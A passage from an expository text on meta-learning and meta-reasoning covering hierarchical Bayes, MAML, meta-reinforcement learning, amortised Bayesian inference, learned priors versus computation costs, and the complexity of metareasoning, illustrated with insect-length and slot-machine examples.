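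Averaged over the whole family, the prior reduces the squared error in the estimated species mean by 31 percent after one specimen, 13 percent after three and only 4 percent after ten. But for species whose mean is more than 4.4 cm away from 10 cm, about one in seven, the plain average of three specimens does better.

So far the biologist has simply known the figures 10 and 3. A **hierarchical Bayesian model** learns them from earlier tasks. In the version that Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, describe, each task $j$ has its own parameter $\phi_j$ (here, the species' mean length), and all these parameters come from one distribution with shared parameters $\theta$ (here, 10 and 3). The learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the data from all the earlier tasks most probable:

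$$p(X\mid\theta)=\prod_j\int p(x_j\mid\phi_j)\,p(\phi_j\mid\theta)\,d\phi_j.$$

The biologist sees only a few specimens of a species, never its true mean, so the integral averages over the values that mean might take. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes.

Suppose the biologist has measured three insects from each of 200 earlier species and averaged each set. The mean of those 200 averages estimates the prior mean of 10 cm. Their variance should be about 10.3, which overestimates the variance between species because each average still contains some individual variation. Subtracting that part, $2^2/3$ or about 1.3, leaves 9, the square of the prior's standard deviation of 3 cm. With 200 species, the estimate of the mean has a standard error of about 0.2 cm. With only five, it would be about 1.4 cm, and a careful biologist would then consider a range of possible priors instead of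 settling on one.

The method's weakness is computational. Grant and colleagues observe that writing down a hierarchical model doesn't provide a way to calculate with it, and the integral may be infeasible to compute for a neural network with many weights.

### Learning where to start

Most neural networks learn by **gradient descent**, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Training usually starts from random weights. Finn and colleagues proposed learning the starting weights, so that a few steps on a few examples would be enough for a new task. Their method, MAML (short for model-agnostic meta-learning), repeats this cycle:

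1. Draw several tasks from the family, with a few examples from each.
2. For each task $i$, begin at the shared starting weights $\theta$ and take one step of size $\alpha$ on those examples, $\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$.
3. Measure the error of the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Move the starting weights to reduce the total of those errors, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$.

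The last step requires knowing how the error after adaptation depends on the weights before it, so an exact calculation must differentiate through the inner step, which involves second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that leaving these out barely reduced accuracy and made the computation about a third faster. When a network had to sort photographs into five unfamiliar categories after one example of each, accuracy was 48.1 percent without second derivatives and 48.7 percent with them. Ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained network reached 28.9 percent, and guessing would give 20 percent.

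In the simplest MAML experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to reproduce the wave from 5, 10 or 20 points. After MAML training, it could do so even when all the points lay in one half of the range, which indicates that the starting weights contained information about the shape the waves share. A second network, trained on all the waves at once and then adjusted on the same points, failed. The same input has a different output in each task, so the best single fit to all the waves is a compromise that resembles none of them. MAML avoids this problem because it optimizes the starting weights for how well the network performs on each task after an adjustment step.

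The insect example shows how a starting point can act as a prior. Suppose the model is one number, the predicted length, and its error is half the average squared distance from the three specimens. Each step of gradient descent then moves the prediction a fixed fraction of the way to the plain average of 14.3. If it starts at 10 and goes halfway each time, it passes through 12.2, 13.25, 13.8 and 14.1. The prediction is almost exactly the Bayesian estimate after three steps, and approaches the plain average if the steps continue. If the outer loop can also set the step size, it will settle on a start of 10 and a single step that covers 27/31 of the distance to the average, which gives the Bayesian estimate exactly.

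Grant and colleagues proved that this holds more widely. For linear regression with squared error, a fixed number of gradient steps from $\theta$ leads to the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on $\theta$. MAML is then a form of empirical Bayes that replaces the integral over each task's parameters with a single best guess. For deep networks the correspondence is only approximate, because stopping early still keeps the weights near their starting point but not necessarily at their most probable values.

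It is also a peculiar prior, because its strength depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data. If the biologist had ten specimens, three half-steps would still leave an eighth of the weight on the starting value of 10 cm, while Bayes' rule would leave about 4 percent. A single best guess also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Grant and colleagues proposed a correction that fits a normal curve around the guess, and reported better results on a standard test of learning from few examples.

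### Learning in a network's activity

The third mechanism uses the changing activity of a recurrent network in the inner loop instead of gradient descent. In 2016, two separate groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang used rewards to train such networks until they could learn through their activity alone, an approach called **meta-reinforcement learning**.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a network on randomly drawn tasks, such as sets of slot machines with new payout rates. The network acts in each task for several rounds. At every step it receives its latest observation, its last action, the reward and a signal for whether the round has ended. Its activity carries over from round to round within a task and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward across all the rounds of a task. After training,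 the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to new tasks only through changes in its activity.

The network has to become a learner because no fixed behaviour suits every task. It can earn more only by using the early rewards to find out which task it is in. It picks up exploration for the same reason. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the objective counts reward over many rounds, so a network gains from exploring early even though nobody has programmed it to explore. With 10 machines and 100 plays, Duan and colleagues' network averaged 83.5 payouts, against 82.8 for Gittins' scores and 49.9 for playing at random. (Gittins' method is optimal for an endless series of plays in which later rewards count for less, so a short series leaves a little room to beat it.)

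The learning procedure that appears in a network's activity can differ in kind from the one that trained its weights. Binz and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang's group with a two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and either situation may bring a reward. Suppose a choice leads to the less likely situation and a reward follows. A learner that repeats whatever came before a reward will make the same choice again. A learner that understands the task will switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarding situation more reliably. Wang's network behaved like the second kind of learner, although an algorithm of the first kind had trained it.

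The same approach works for prediction. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the insect problem with about 30 lines of code. The program draws a species mean from the family, draws specimens around it and feeds their lengths to the network one at a time. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next specimen. The program scores this prediction against the specimen's actual length, and gradient steps adjust the weights to improve the score. The network was never given the figures 10, 3 and 2, or Bayes' rule, but by the end of training its predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian ones.

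### Why training leads to Bayesian prediction

A theorem that the statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 explains this match. It applies to forecasts that give a probability to every possible outcome. Each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a forecast that almost ruled out the actual outcome scores very badly. The theorem states that no forecasting rule has a better average score over the task family than the Bayesian **posterior predictive distribution**, which for the insects is the normal curve around 13.8 cm.

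The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster would see the same data, say specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm. They involve many different species, some with a true mean of 13 cm and some of 15, in the proportions that the posterior gives. The next specimen, across all these occasions, therefore follows the posterior predictive distribution $p$ exactly. If a rival forecaster uses some other distribution $r$, its average shortfall on these occasions is

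$$\sum_{x} p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)},$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $r$ to $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ and $p$ are the same. Since the rival can't win for any particular set of data, it can't win on average over all of them.

Suppose the rival treats the average of three specimens as the species' true mean and predicts a spread of 2 cm around it. Over the whole family, its average shortfall in log probability is about 0.04 (natural log), so it typically gives about 4 percent less probability to the observed length. It loses a little by ignoring other species and a little more by not allowing for the error in that average.

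Meta-training maximises the same score, averaged over a large sample of simulated tasks. The only difference is that it searches over settings of a network's weights instead of all possible forecasting rules. If some setting reproduces the Bayesian predictions and training finds the best setting, the trained network must predict as a Bayesian would, because only the Bayesian forecast achieves the best score. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, which covers choosing actions as well as forecasting.

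They call the result **amortisation**, which means doing most of the computation once, in training, so that later problems need little. Standard methods of approximate Bayesian inference must repeat a long calculation whenever new data arrive, while a trained network needs a single pass. Meta-training also needs only samples from the task family, not a formula for the prior. Binz and colleagues see this as its main attraction for psychology, where researchers often have to guess the prior. They cite a model of how people learn the relation between two quantities. Its designers had to assume how often people expect each kind of relation, and chose 98.8 percent for straight lines, 1.1 percent for quadratic curves and 0.1 percent for everything else. A network could learn these proportions from a large enough collection of real cases.

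### Do trained networks really act like Bayesians?

The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not reach. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close trained networks come. They chose 14 problems for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Ten were prediction problems, such as forecasting the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four involved choosing between two slot machines. They trained ten recurrent networks on each problem, using tasks that lasted 20 steps.

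The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian solutions. The ten networks differed from one another early in training, then converged on the same behaviour. They also continued to do well on tasks of 30 steps, although the longest tasks in training had only 20.

Mikulik and colleagues then looked for the Bayesian calculation inside the networks. To predict a coin, a Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first one's activity into those counts. A Bayesian starting from the translated counts would make nearly the same predictions as the first network in both kinds of problem. Translating counts into activity worked less well, probably because the networks store more than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but they may produce different activity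 in a network, and nothing in training rewards it for merging them.

The evidence about behaviour is stronger than the evidence about what goes on inside the networks. For the slot machines, the translator could recover the Bayesian's counts about as accurately from untrained networks as from trained ones. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of all its past inputs, and a good translator can extract the counts from that trace. Training then makes the network's output depend on the counts in the right way.

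More recent work extends the result to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers process a whole sequence together instead of passing activity from step to step. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained one on 12.8 million short sequences of examples from regression problems. On 1,000 test sequences, the squared difference between its predictions and the Bayesian ones was below 0.01. The researchers also calculated the regression coefficients implied by the transformer's outputs, and these followed the Bayesian coefficients too. All of these comparisons require problems with a known Bayesian answer, so the problems are simple.

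### Training that misses the optimum

Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the best weights, and they cite cases in which it did not. Duan and colleagues found one such case. With 50 slot machines and 500 plays, their network averaged 438.9 payouts, against 463.7 for Gittins' method. They then trained an identical network to copy the choices that Gittins' method makes, and it performed as well as the method. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the outer loop had failed to find it. Problems with several connected situations showed a similar pattern. With 10 rounds to learn in, the network scored higher than every other method, with 156.2 against 150.2 for the next best. With 100 rounds, it scored 1,913.7, below the best method's 1,973.9.

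A researcher can detect such a shortfall only by comparing the network with something else. On hard problems where the exact answer is unavailable, which is where meta-learning would be most useful, the best available check is another approximation. Correcting a network's mistaken assumption is also slow. A researcher who decides that species' lengths change with the seasons can alter a Bayesian model directly, but has to retrain a network from the beginning.

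### Tasks outside the family

Even a perfectly trained network is optimal only on average over its own task family. Suppose the biologist then measures three giant stick insects that average 30 cm. The old prior pulls the estimate down to 27.4 cm. Exact Bayesian inference recovers as data accumulate, reaching 29.7 cm after 30 specimens with the same average, but a trained network may not. Its training included practically no insects of that length, so errors on them had practically no effect on the score that the outer loop optimized.

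Binz and colleagues cite David Wolpert's result that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a learner that gains on one family of tasks must lose on others. How soon performance drops outside the training family depends on the problem. Mikulik and colleagues' networks handled tasks 50% longer than those in training, but networks that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni meta-trained to combine words according to rules often failed on sequences longer than the ones they were trained on.

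Training on a wider family of tasks extends the range of tasks a system can handle. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) varies the prior from task to task, so the network must infer from the data which prior applies, as in hierarchical Bayesian inference. For the biologist, this would mean training on beetles, moths and stick insects, each group with its own average and spread. But a prior beyond the range covered in training is still outside the family.

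Meta-training also does not specifically teach an agent to detect when a task falls outside the family it was trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards ambiguity, meaning they act in an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the odds. People tend to be more wary, which can be useful where mistakes are dangerous. The paper modifies the training to make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge, and the agents showed both sensitivities in standard decision experiments.

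### Who decides what to learn?

In all these examples, somebody has already decided what the learner should learn. The biologist wants to predict length, and the outer loop scores predictions of length. In *The hard problem of meta-learning is what-to-learn*, a 2024 commentary on the review, Prat and Lamm argue that this leaves out the harder part. A person who finds several specimens of an unknown insect must realise that their average length is worth estimating before working out how to estimate it well. Prat and Lamm think more varied training doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model is still confined to the kinds of task its designers thought to include.

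Prat and Lamm argue that evolution deals with the problem in nature. Natural selection favours whatever learning helps an animal survive and reproduce, rather than rewarding it for each task separately. Over generations, this shapes what a species attends to and what it can learn. Prat and Lamm would like artificial learners to have a similarly broad objective and to work out their own tasks from it. They suggest imitating experiments on animals rather than on people, because nobody can explain the task to an animal. For example, a sparrow that finds food under sand of a certain colour has to discover for itself that colour matters.

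Binz and colleagues replied that they sympathised, but that evolution is not the most useful starting point for building models of human thought, because researchers would not want to simulate all of it first. They propose measuring what people already expect and care about, and training on that. One technique they mention is to have people generate sample tasks, which reveal their expectations. Another is to have a language model write realistic classification problems. A network meta-trained on such problems reproduced many known effects in how people learn categories. Binz and colleagues gave a similar answer to two other commentators, Calderan and Visalli, who asked what justifies the choice of training data. They accepted that a meta-learned model has a prior, but said researchers can measure it by collecting samples instead of having to write it down.

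This is a reasonable defence of meta-learning as a tool for psychologists, who usually know which task they are studying. But it doesn't resolve Prat and Lamm's objection to meta-learning as a route to general intelligence. Better samples make the outer loop's tasks more realistic, but every classification problem still comes with its categories and correct answers, so the network never has to discover that there is a category to learn.

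## The two ideas compared on one problem

Once somebody has fixed the tasks and the rewards, a single quantity can measure both how well an agent thinks and how well it has learned from earlier tasks. Let $\theta$ stand for what the agent knows about the task family, such as its prior, and let $\pi$ be its metalevel policy. On a task $T$ drawn from the family, the agent performs $N$ computations at a cost of $c$ each and then takes an action $a$, which earns the reward $r_T(a)$. Its average payoff is

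$$J(\theta,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[r_T(a)-cN\big].$$

Meta-reasoning searches for the best $\pi$ with $\theta$ fixed, while meta-learning searches for a better $\theta$ with $\pi$ fixed. MAML, for example, uses a fixed number of gradient steps per task and improves the starting weights for those steps.

An agent choosing its computations can't calculate $J$ directly, because it doesn't know the true family. It has to average over the tasks that $\theta$ leads it to expect, so a mistake in $\theta$ also distorts its judgment of which computations are worthwhile.

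Another version of the objective measures thinking by how far it moves the agent from its habits. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) measures this as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in a particular situation and its default probabilities. The best default is the average of its choice probabilities across all situations. If a commuter should turn left nine days in ten and right on the tenth, choosing correctly from an even default takes one bit of processing every day. With a 90 percent habit of turning left, it takes 0.15 bits on an ordinary day and 3.3 bits on the exceptional one, for an average of 0.47. *Hierarchical Expert Networks for Meta-Learning* (2019) applies the same objective to groups of specialised networks and a selector that chooses among them.

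### The same choice with a learned prior

In the earlier example, the agent chose between a sure 0.5 and an option with an unknown success rate, and each simulation reduced its payoff by 0.01. With a uniform prior, the agent ran between two and five simulations under the best rule. Now suppose the agent has learned from earlier tasks that success rates follow a Beta(20,20) distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.078, so about four options in five have a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

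A uniform prior followed by 19 successes and 19 failures gives exactly this distribution. The agent therefore begins a new task as if it had already run 38 simulations. One more success would raise its estimate only from 0.5 to 21/41, or about 0.512, so the first simulation gains

$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{21}{41}-\tfrac12\Big)=\tfrac{1}{164}\approx 0.006,$$

which is less than its cost. A longer plan doesn't help either. Hay and colleagues' limit for this problem was 22 simulations, and the agent starts beyond it. The best rule is never to simulate.

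This saves effort as long as the prior is right. An agent that kept the uniform prior would run an average of 3.2 simulations on each option from this family. These simulations would improve its choice by 0.010 but cost 0.032.

But suppose the next option in fact succeeds 90 percent of the time. Under the learned prior, the chance of a rate that high is about one in ten billion. The two options look equally good to the agent, and if it breaks the tie by taking the sure one, it gives up 0.4 in expected payoff. A single simulation would have had a 90 percent chance of succeeding, and a success would have led the agent to choose the better option, even though its estimate of the success rate would still have been only 0.512. An agent with the uniform prior would have chosen the better option 98 percent of the time.

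| Average payoff after costs | Options from the Beta(20,20) family | An option that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the uniform prior | 0.478 | 0.870 |
| Agent with the learned prior | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If about one option in 18 were like the second column, the losses would cancel everything the agent saved on the others.

### How each depends on the other

Better meta-reasoning would not have helped this agent, because it already chose its computations optimally given its beliefs. For any prior with a mean of one half and variance $\sigma^2$, the first simulation succeeds half the time and a success raises the estimate to $\tfrac12+2\sigma^2$, so the expected gain is $\sigma^2$. This is 1/12 for the uniform prior and 1/164 for Beta(20,20). The agent should therefore compare the variance of the family, which it has to learn from earlier tasks, with the utility it loses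 by running a simulation. If that loss is 0.01, one simulation is worth running when the standard deviation is above 0.1.

Suppose the agent allowed even a 5 percent chance that the new option came from outside the family, where every success rate was equally likely. The variance would then rise to about 0.01, the point at which the first simulation becomes worth running.

The agent's choice of computations also affects what it can learn about the family. If it saw one result from each option, it could learn the average success rate but not how widely the rates vary, because either family would produce successes half the time. To learn how widely they vary, it needs at least two results from the same option. Two such results agree two times in three if rates are uniform, but only 51 percent of the time under Beta(20,20). An agent that always runs at least two simulations collects these pairs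 as a by-product, and after about 100 options it could tell the two families apart fairly reliably.

Once the agent has learned that rates cluster, however, it stops simulating. If it also takes the sure option every time, it gets no more evidence about the unknown ones, so it won't notice if the family changes. Occasional simulations would protect it. The agent estimates that each simulation has a net loss of 0.004, so checking one option in ten would lower its average payoff by just 0.0004. If the family had shifted to options that succeed 90 percent of the time, ten checks would produce about nine successes, which would be very unlikely under the old prior. An agent that maximises its payoff on each task separately won't run these checks, because their main benefit comes in later tasks.

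That benefit depends on how often the knowledge will be useful again. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained a network on problems with three slot machines and gave it no bonus for exploring. Each problem was repeated for a block of episodes. When blocks averaged 30 episodes, the network explored early and earned more than either of two standard exploration rules. Its performance dropped sharply with shorter blocks, and it also failed to explore when it could see too little of its past.

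Using a learned prior takes computation too, particularly when the agent is unsure what the family is like. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) asked people to choose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes. Each flight was either on time or delayed. Each airline's reliability varied by route around its own overall level, so experience on one route helped predict the next. People chose better airlines at the start of later routes, which suggests that they used what they had learned on earlier ones.

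Khosravi and colleagues then compared models of what people carried from one route to the next. One model started afresh on each route, and another planned with all its remaining uncertainty about the airlines. Other models fell between these two, drawing a few possible versions of the prior and planning with only those. The model with a single draw predicted people's choices best. Among the models tested, then, a coarse prior fitted better than either no prior or a full one, though this doesn't establish that people literally draw samples. In the simulation example, an agent of this kind that was unsure whether success rates cluster or spread would assume one or the other on each task, so it would simulate several times on some tasks and not at all on others.

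### Cases that cross the line

Amortised inference doesn't belong clearly to either idea, because training across tasks can reduce the computation needed for each task. Binz and colleagues say one advantage of meta-learning is that it can produce a nearly optimal learner even when exact Bayesian inference is intractable. In such a case, the learner may have plenty of data and lack only computation.

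Amortisation can also happen without meta-learning. In the original example, the agent could work out the best action for all 276 possible records of successes and failures, store the answers, and look them up for every later option. This would save computation, but the agent would learn nothing about the family because the stored answers follow entirely from the uniform prior. Training a network on data from real tasks can also correct the prior.

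Deciding whether to build the table is a meta-reasoning problem that spans many tasks. The optimal rule gains about 0.0034 more per option than the myopic rule, which needs no table. If building the table took as much computation as 100 simulations, the agent would have to face about 300 options before the extra gain made up for that computation.

Choosing among whole algorithms is another mixed case. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments by John Payne and coworkers in which people used fast rules of thumb under time pressure and more accurate methods when they had time. When a few outcomes were much more probable than the rest, people tended to focus on those. Adjusting to a deadline or a set of probabilities is meta-reasoning. But people's preferences among strategies also change with experience, and Lieder and Griffiths model this as learning which strategy suits which type of problem.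 Oh and Gobet classify their model as a contextual bandit, in which a gambler sees some features of the situation before choosing a slot machine.

The bandit comparison works better here than it did for simulations, because trying a poor strategy on a real problem can lead to a worse answer to that problem. A person testing strategies has to balance exploration against reward, as the gambler does. Testing a strategy can involve both meta-reasoning, which is choosing a strategy for the current problem, and meta-learning, which is using the result to choose better next time.

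### How much effort to spend on learning

The hardest case to classify is a learner that decides how hard to work at learning. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies Through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, call their treatment of this problem the **learning effort framework**. The learner performs a task while it is still learning it, from time 0 to time $T$. At each moment it chooses a control signal $g(t)$, which represents effort, to maximise

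$$V=\int_0^T \gamma^t\big[\eta P(t)-C(g(t))\big]\,dt.$$

Here $P(t)$ is its performance, $\eta$ converts performance into reward, $C$ is the cost of effort, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. Like the joint objective, the formula subtracts a cost from reward, but it adds up the reward over the whole learning period.

In the simplest version, a single artificial neuron learns to tell which of two overlapping groups a number came from. Effort amplifies the neuron's weight, which changes both its current answers and how it learns. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found the best effort schedule by calculating the whole course of learning, adjusting the effort at every moment to raise $V$, and repeating. This schedule puts most of the effort at the start. Reward minus the penalty for effort is lower at first, but the neuron learns faster, so it is higher later. More effort is worthwhile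 when later rewards count for more, and less when the groups overlap more, because effort cannot reduce the overlap.

In a larger network, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues let the learner divide its effort among three pairs of handwritten digits. Under the best plan, the learner concentrated first on telling 0 from 1, the easiest pair, and later on the harder pairs, 7 and 1, then 8 and 9. It never dropped a pair completely. They suggest that this may prevent the network from forgetting what it learned earlier.

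They call all of this meta-learning, but putting in effort during a task to perform better on that same task is closer to meta-reasoning, with steps of learning as the computations. The framework also contains ordinary meta-learning as a special case. If the control signal is the network's starting weights, and performance is the average over several tasks after one gradient step, maximising $V$ amounts to MAML. (In their experiments, starting weights chosen for one step could do much worse than weights chosen for several.) So the same equation can describe either idea, depending on whether the learner adjusts its effort during a task or its starting point for a family of tasks.

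To find the best schedule this way, someone must be able to predict the whole course of learning. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues could do so because they mostly used linear networks, whose average behaviour follows known equations. A student starting the piano has no such equations. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, found a rule that needs far less information. If the cost of learning at rate $\mu$ is $\beta\mu^2$ and later rewards count in full, the best rate at time $t$ is

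$$\mu^*(t)=\sqrt{\frac{P(T)-P(t)}{\beta}},$$

where $P(T)$ is the performance the learner will reach by the end if it follows the best schedule. In other words, the cost of effort at each moment should equal the improvement still to come. A learner who is at 60 percent and will finish at 90 should start fast. By the time it reaches 80 percent, the remaining gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, and the rate should have fallen by about 42 percent.

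The learner still has to estimate its final result, and Njaradi and colleagues propose that it does so from memory. It compares its progress so far with its progress on earlier tasks, then averages the final results of those tasks, giving the most similar ones the most weight. They tested this on 1,000 tasks in a row, and the predictions improved as memories accumulated. The two ideas are easy to separate here because setting the rate is a meta-reasoning decision, while learning to predict the final result is meta-learning.

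With this rule, the learner still did better than with the best constant rate when its predicted final performance was off by up to 20 percent, although larger errors could leave it worse off. The most damaging error is to predict no further improvement, because the formula then sets the rate to zero. Performance stays where it is, which seems to confirm the prediction, much as the agent with the Beta(20,20) prior never runs the simulation that might change its beliefs.

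### Planning how to think while learning the environment

In the simulation example, the agent does all its thinking and then acts once. But someone who chooses between two restaurants every week keeps learning from the meals and can think again before each choice. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) models such situations as a **meta-Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process** (meta-BAMDP).

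An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of rewards and of moving between states. A Bayes-adaptive one lets them be unknown and makes the agent's beliefs about them part of the state, so the agent can plan for what it will learn. The meta version adds a record of how much planning the agent has done. Its state has three parts:

- $s$, the situation in the environment
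- $b$, the agent's belief about the environment, based on real outcomes
- $\tilde b$, the part of the tree of possible futures that the agent has worked through

A physical action can change $s$ and $b$ and earn a reward, while a computation changes only $\tilde b$ and incurs a penalty of $c$. Whenever the agent takes a physical action, it must choose the one that looks best given its planning so far.

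Godara and Alemán apply this to slot machines with unknown payout rates and a limited number of plays. The belief $b$ is the number of wins and losses on each machine. In one computation, the agent considers one possible play and works out what it would believe after a win and after a loss. Where its planning ends, the agent assumes it will stay with whichever machine looks best at that point.

Suppose machine A has won three times in five plays, so its estimated rate is 4/7. Machine B is untried, with an estimate of 1/2, and five plays remain. Without further thought, A is worth $5\times\tfrac47\approx2.86$ and B is worth 2.5. The agent now works through one play of B. A win would raise B's estimate to 2/3, and the remaining four plays would be worth 2.67. After a loss, the agent would go back to A for four plays worth 2.29. The value of trying B is therefore

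$$\tfrac12(1+2.67)+\tfrac12(2.29)\approx2.98,$$

and the agent switches to B. It discovered that exploration was worthwhile only by thinking one step ahead. With two plays left, the same computation would put B at 1.12 against 1.14 for A, and the agent would stay with A.

The full problem is so large that, by brute force, Godara and Alemán could solve it for two machines only up to two plays. Two theorems let them discard many of the possibilities. The first is that the optimal policy never does a stretch of thinking that leaves its next action unchanged. Any thinking that helps only with later plays can wait until the agent reaches them, and many of the situations it might prepare for will never arise. This relies on the penalty for computation being the same at every point, which would not be true for a robot that has to cross a radioactive area. The second theorem is that, in these bandit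 problems, thinking about a machine never lowers its estimated value. The agent can therefore stop thinking once one machine looks at least as good as the others could after complete planning.

These results extended the exact solution to tasks with six plays. For longer tasks, Godara and Alemán limited how much planning the agent could keep in memory. Loosening this limit as far as their computers allowed didn't change the results, but they couldn't compare those results with the true optimum.

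The main prediction is that agents explore less when thinking is expensive, because the choice they make without thinking is the greedy one. As the cost rises, the simulated agents pay less attention to uncertain options and repeat their choices more. This agrees with earlier experiments in which people did the same under time pressure or while holding other things in memory. The agents also explore uncertain options more when they have more plays left, as people do. Godara and Alemán make several further predictions:

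- When thinking is cheap, exploration continues until later in the task. When it is expensive, agents do what little thinking they do near the beginning.
- Agents with cheap computation think most when both machines rarely pay out, while agents with expensive computation think most when both pay out often.
- In short tasks, a small change in the cost of thinking can switch behaviour from nearly optimal to nearly greedy. In longer tasks the change is more gradual.
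- Time pressure should reduce earnings most when rewards are plentiful and one machine is clearly better. It should have the largest effect on when people explore if rewards are scarce.

Godara and Alemán did not fit the model to individual people's choices, so it agrees with experiments only on the direction of the effects. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proposed a resource-rational account of human exploration, though Godara and Alemán believe theirs is the first.

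The model also makes the agent implausibly good at deciding when to think. In the earlier example, the result of a simulation was uncertain. Here, the result of working through a possible play follows from what the agent already knows. An agent that thinks only when doing so will change its mind must in effect know the result in advance. Godara and Alemán consider the objection that an agent with two machines could then skip the thinking and play the other machine. They reply that the model requires the agent to act on the values it has worked out, and that its planning carries over to later plays. This keeps the model consistent, but a person would still need some other way to recognise which thoughts are likely to be useful.

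The agent in these bandit problems learns within a task but doesn't meta-learn, because it starts every new pair of machines with a uniform prior, however many pairs it has already played. In principle, its belief $b$ could also carry what it has learned about the whole family from one task to the next. The agent would then take into account how its thinking and playing on the current machines might help with later ones, which the agent with the Beta(20,20) prior failed to do. But there would be many more possible states, and even without them Godara and Alemán could solve the problem exactly only up to six plays.

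## Why choosing computations must itself be learned

With one unknown option and a limit of 22 simulations, the simulation example had only 276 possible belief states. Under the same limit, two unknown options give 14,950 states, five give about 65 million, and 25 give nearly two quintillion. An agent that worked backwards through all of these states to decide which simulation to run would use far more computation than a good decision could save.

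### How hard the choice is

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that three problems most meta-reasoning systems face in some form are **NP-hard**, so there is probably no fast method for solving them, even one that avoids listing every state. A fast method here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

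One of the three problems is dividing time between tasks. A newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computation would save in each city. Its best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the plan because much of the third city's saving comes only in the sixth hour. If each hour spent on a city saved less than the one before, the company could give each hour to the city where it helped most. But programs often need a set-up period before they improve anything, or speed up again when they switch methods. This is the mildest of the three results because a table of partial answers still solves the problem when the number of time steps is modest.

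Another problem is choosing which option to examine. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or earn 1 by not digging. Gold is worth 5 but has only a 1 in 8 chance of being there, while silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with a 1 in 2 chance. The robot has five units of time. Testing for silver takes three, and testing for gold or copper takes two. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could change its choice, so it should test for gold next. Otherwise it should test for copper. This plan earns 2.28 on average, against 2.25 for starting with copper and 2.23 for starting with gold. With many sites, even deciding which to test first is NP-hard, including when the robot can test each site only once.

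The hardest case is working out what situation the agent is in. A robot at the edge of a gap in the floor doesn't know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong move would destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a yes would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something and listening for it to land. That test can never identify the gap by itself, so a myopic rule, which looks only one test ahead, would give it no value, but its result determines which test the robot should run next. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The best plan has to specify what to do after each possible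 random result.

These proofs concern the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not offer them as an argument against meta-reasoning. A method could still be fast on most problems, or fast and nearly optimal on all of them. The proofs also assume a fixed limit on thinking, so they do not show how hard the choice is when each computation instead subtracts from the value of the result.

### Planning while the world moves

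The downsides of deliberating are more complicated for an agent that plans as it goes. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Like the robot in the radioactive area, the rover must choose at each step between acting and planning, and Lin and colleagues model this choice as the same kind of decision process.

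They proved that the time needed to solve this process is at most polynomial in the time needed to run the planning program to the end. This result rests on different assumptions from the NP-hardness results, so it is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. It assumes that the program's progress is completely predictable, so thinking leads along a single known path instead of branching. The bound may also be very large, because running the planner to the end may already take an enormous time. An appendix to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* shows that meta-reasoning is no easier than planning. The proof takes an arbitrary planning problem and adds states in which the agent can think before it sets off, so that solving the new meta-reasoning problem also solves the original.

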